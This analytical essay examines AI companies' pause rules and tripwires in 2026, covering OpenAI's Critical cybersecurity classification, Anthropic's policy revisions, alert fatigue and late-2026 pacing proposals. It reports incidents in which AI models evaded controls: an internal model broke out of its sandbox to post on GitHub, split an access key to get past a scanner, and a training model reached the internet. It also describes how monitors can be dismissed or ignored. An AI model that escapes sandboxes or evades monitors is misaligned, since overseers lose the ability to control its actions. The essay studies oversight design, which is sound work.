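OpenAI's models reached these levels in 2026. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Later that year it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it classed as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI released at High for AI self-improvement, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes.

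The framework requires safeguards for a model that reaches Critical, the highest danger level, but does not forbid its release. Reaching that level led OpenAI to tighten containment and restrict who could use the model with fewer refusals. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI has no fifth level above Critical to test for, so the next large improvement in hacking ability will not cross another threshold.

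OpenAI also paused work at least three times during the year. The published accounts allow a rough separation of what its rules required from what people chose:

| Event | What a written rule required | What OpenAI chose to do |
|---|---|---|
| An internal model built for long tasks gets around its sandbox (disclosed 20 July) | OpenAI mentions no rule | Withdraw the model, build new tests and monitoring, then restore limited access |
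| Astra may be at Critical (7 August) | Sufficient safeguards during development | Monitor Astra whenever it uses tools |
| The Hugging Face incident and Astra's results (August) | OpenAI mentions no rule that required a pause | Pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and hold back its largest planned run |
| A model in training reaches the internet (September) | Pause the activity if responders could not rule out a real breach within 30 minutes, if the alert was of the highest priority | Pause reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment |

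Most of these pauses were choices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its own standards. Sam Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, attributed the pauses to unreleased models showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI then decided when each kind of work could resume, and many tasks were still paused in mid-August.

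The same post contains the clearest tripwire OpenAI has published. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule has a condition, a deadline and an action, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue.

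The September escape came a few weeks later, and monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models. But neither that account nor Business Today's mentions the 30-minute rule or when the run stopped, so the case is good evidence for the monitoring but only weak evidence for the tripwire.

These choices also show that companies can stop without a rule. Roon, an OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz, thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this hurt its own research. But people's choices can be inconsistent. OpenAI probably withdrew that model in May or June, since it had restored access several weeks before 20 July. In roughly the same period, on-call staff let the hacking test continue after finding agents on the message board.

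### How tripwires fail

A company approaching a threshold can move it. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026.

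Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, commits the company to delay highly capable models in two situations. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and its own are worse. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not promise to. So in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless, the policy does not require a delay.

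The policy's change log also records smaller adjustments. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security standard had to stop. In April and July 2026 it reworded the threshold for AI that automates research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the old pace, the threshold isn't crossed under the July wording, although AI is responsible for half the progress. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not show. That aim is sensible, but the example shows how much whether a threshold is crossed depends on its definition.

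Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher lines would have forced a unilateral pause or slowdown, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed it. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Still, his account is unusually direct evidence that a severe penalty can distort the measurement that triggers it.

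Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revision and had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, though he accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a firmer promise. Anthropic announced the change before reaching the higher levels, which was better than quietly redefining a test when it reached them. But its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, so the rule they changed might soon have applied.

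*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests countering this sort of drift by acting on the commitments people would have written in 2020, such as pausing if a model seemed to deceive its developers. But nobody wrote them, and anyone who writes them now will tend to pick ones whose conditions have already been met.

Even when a threshold doesn't change, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) found its levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and newer models are available before such studies finish. Models can also make results harder to interpret by recognising tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra seems to do more often than its predecessor.

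Anthropic handled this doubt well in May 2025 by activating the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed. This was an example of Karnofsky's buffer, and the burden of acting early was manageable. A buffer would be much harder to respect if crossing it meant a pause that might last years.

Tripwires can miss dangers that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an internal model, told to post its results only to Slack, spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access key, so the model split the key in two and reassembled it later. OpenAI's existing tests had not covered this behaviour, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Karnofsky also warned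 that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents.

A general rule could cover part of this gap, such as pausing any run in which an agent gets around a restriction in a way staff have not seen before. This would have stopped the GitHub case without anyone having to predict it. The rule would need a good definition of "restriction", or researchers would argue about every case.

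A company can also set its triggers so low that people stop acting on them. Diario TI reports that OpenAI doesn't page staff at all hours about everything it monitors because of false alarms. Alerts about frontier training can wake someone at any time, alerts about most other activity wait for working hours, and the company has turned off paging for its internal coding agents. Suppose responders get 20 critical alerts a week and 1 in 100 is real. They will see a real one about every five weeks, and if they dismiss every alert, they will be right 99% of the time.

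OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, and in the long run it wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. An automatic pause helps when people are asleep or unsure, but it does little if they can dismiss an alert with one click. The monitor on the long-running internal model has this weakness because it pauses the session but lets the user, who usually wants the task finished, continue if they think the alarm was false. A company could test for this by mixing fake escapes in with the real alerts and counting how many of the fakes its staff dismiss.

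### Judgement, fixed rules and the proposals of late 2026

Karnofsky's experience made him more sceptical of binding rules. He thinks it is hard to write a commitment today that will still reduce risk in two years, and that a bad one wastes safety staff's time. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. A careful company that stops alone may just fall behind, and if the evidence of danger is unclear, others may think it is raising a false alarm.

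He now prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. His best example is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The old policy made it a company-wide goal to prevent jailbreaks for certain weapons-related uses, and he believes Anthropic would have achieved less without it. The goals for the higher levels, such as protecting models from theft by states, produced less urgency because they seemed so far out of reach.

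These are good arguments against promising an indefinite pause years ahead, but they are much weaker against a rule that freezes one test for half an hour. Such a rule requires no forecast of future models, gives competitors almost no advantage, and can be corrected within weeks if it works badly. Companies could therefore set rules in advance for minor, reversible stops and leave larger decisions, such as how long to hold back a major training run, to people who can see the evidence at the time. They could also delay any loosening of a rule by a month or two, and never apply the looser version to a model already in training. This would let them learn from mistakes without changing the rule in the middle of an alert.

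Expensive stops probably need rules that bind competitors too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Governments could also block risky training. A wait has a clear deadline and doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is dangerous, although someone would have to define "much stronger". The wait would also reduce companies' fear of falling behind, at least among those under the same law.

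Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to measure than the ability to help make a weapon, but less closely related to the danger. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the training method by which OpenAI's agents had learned to use the message board.
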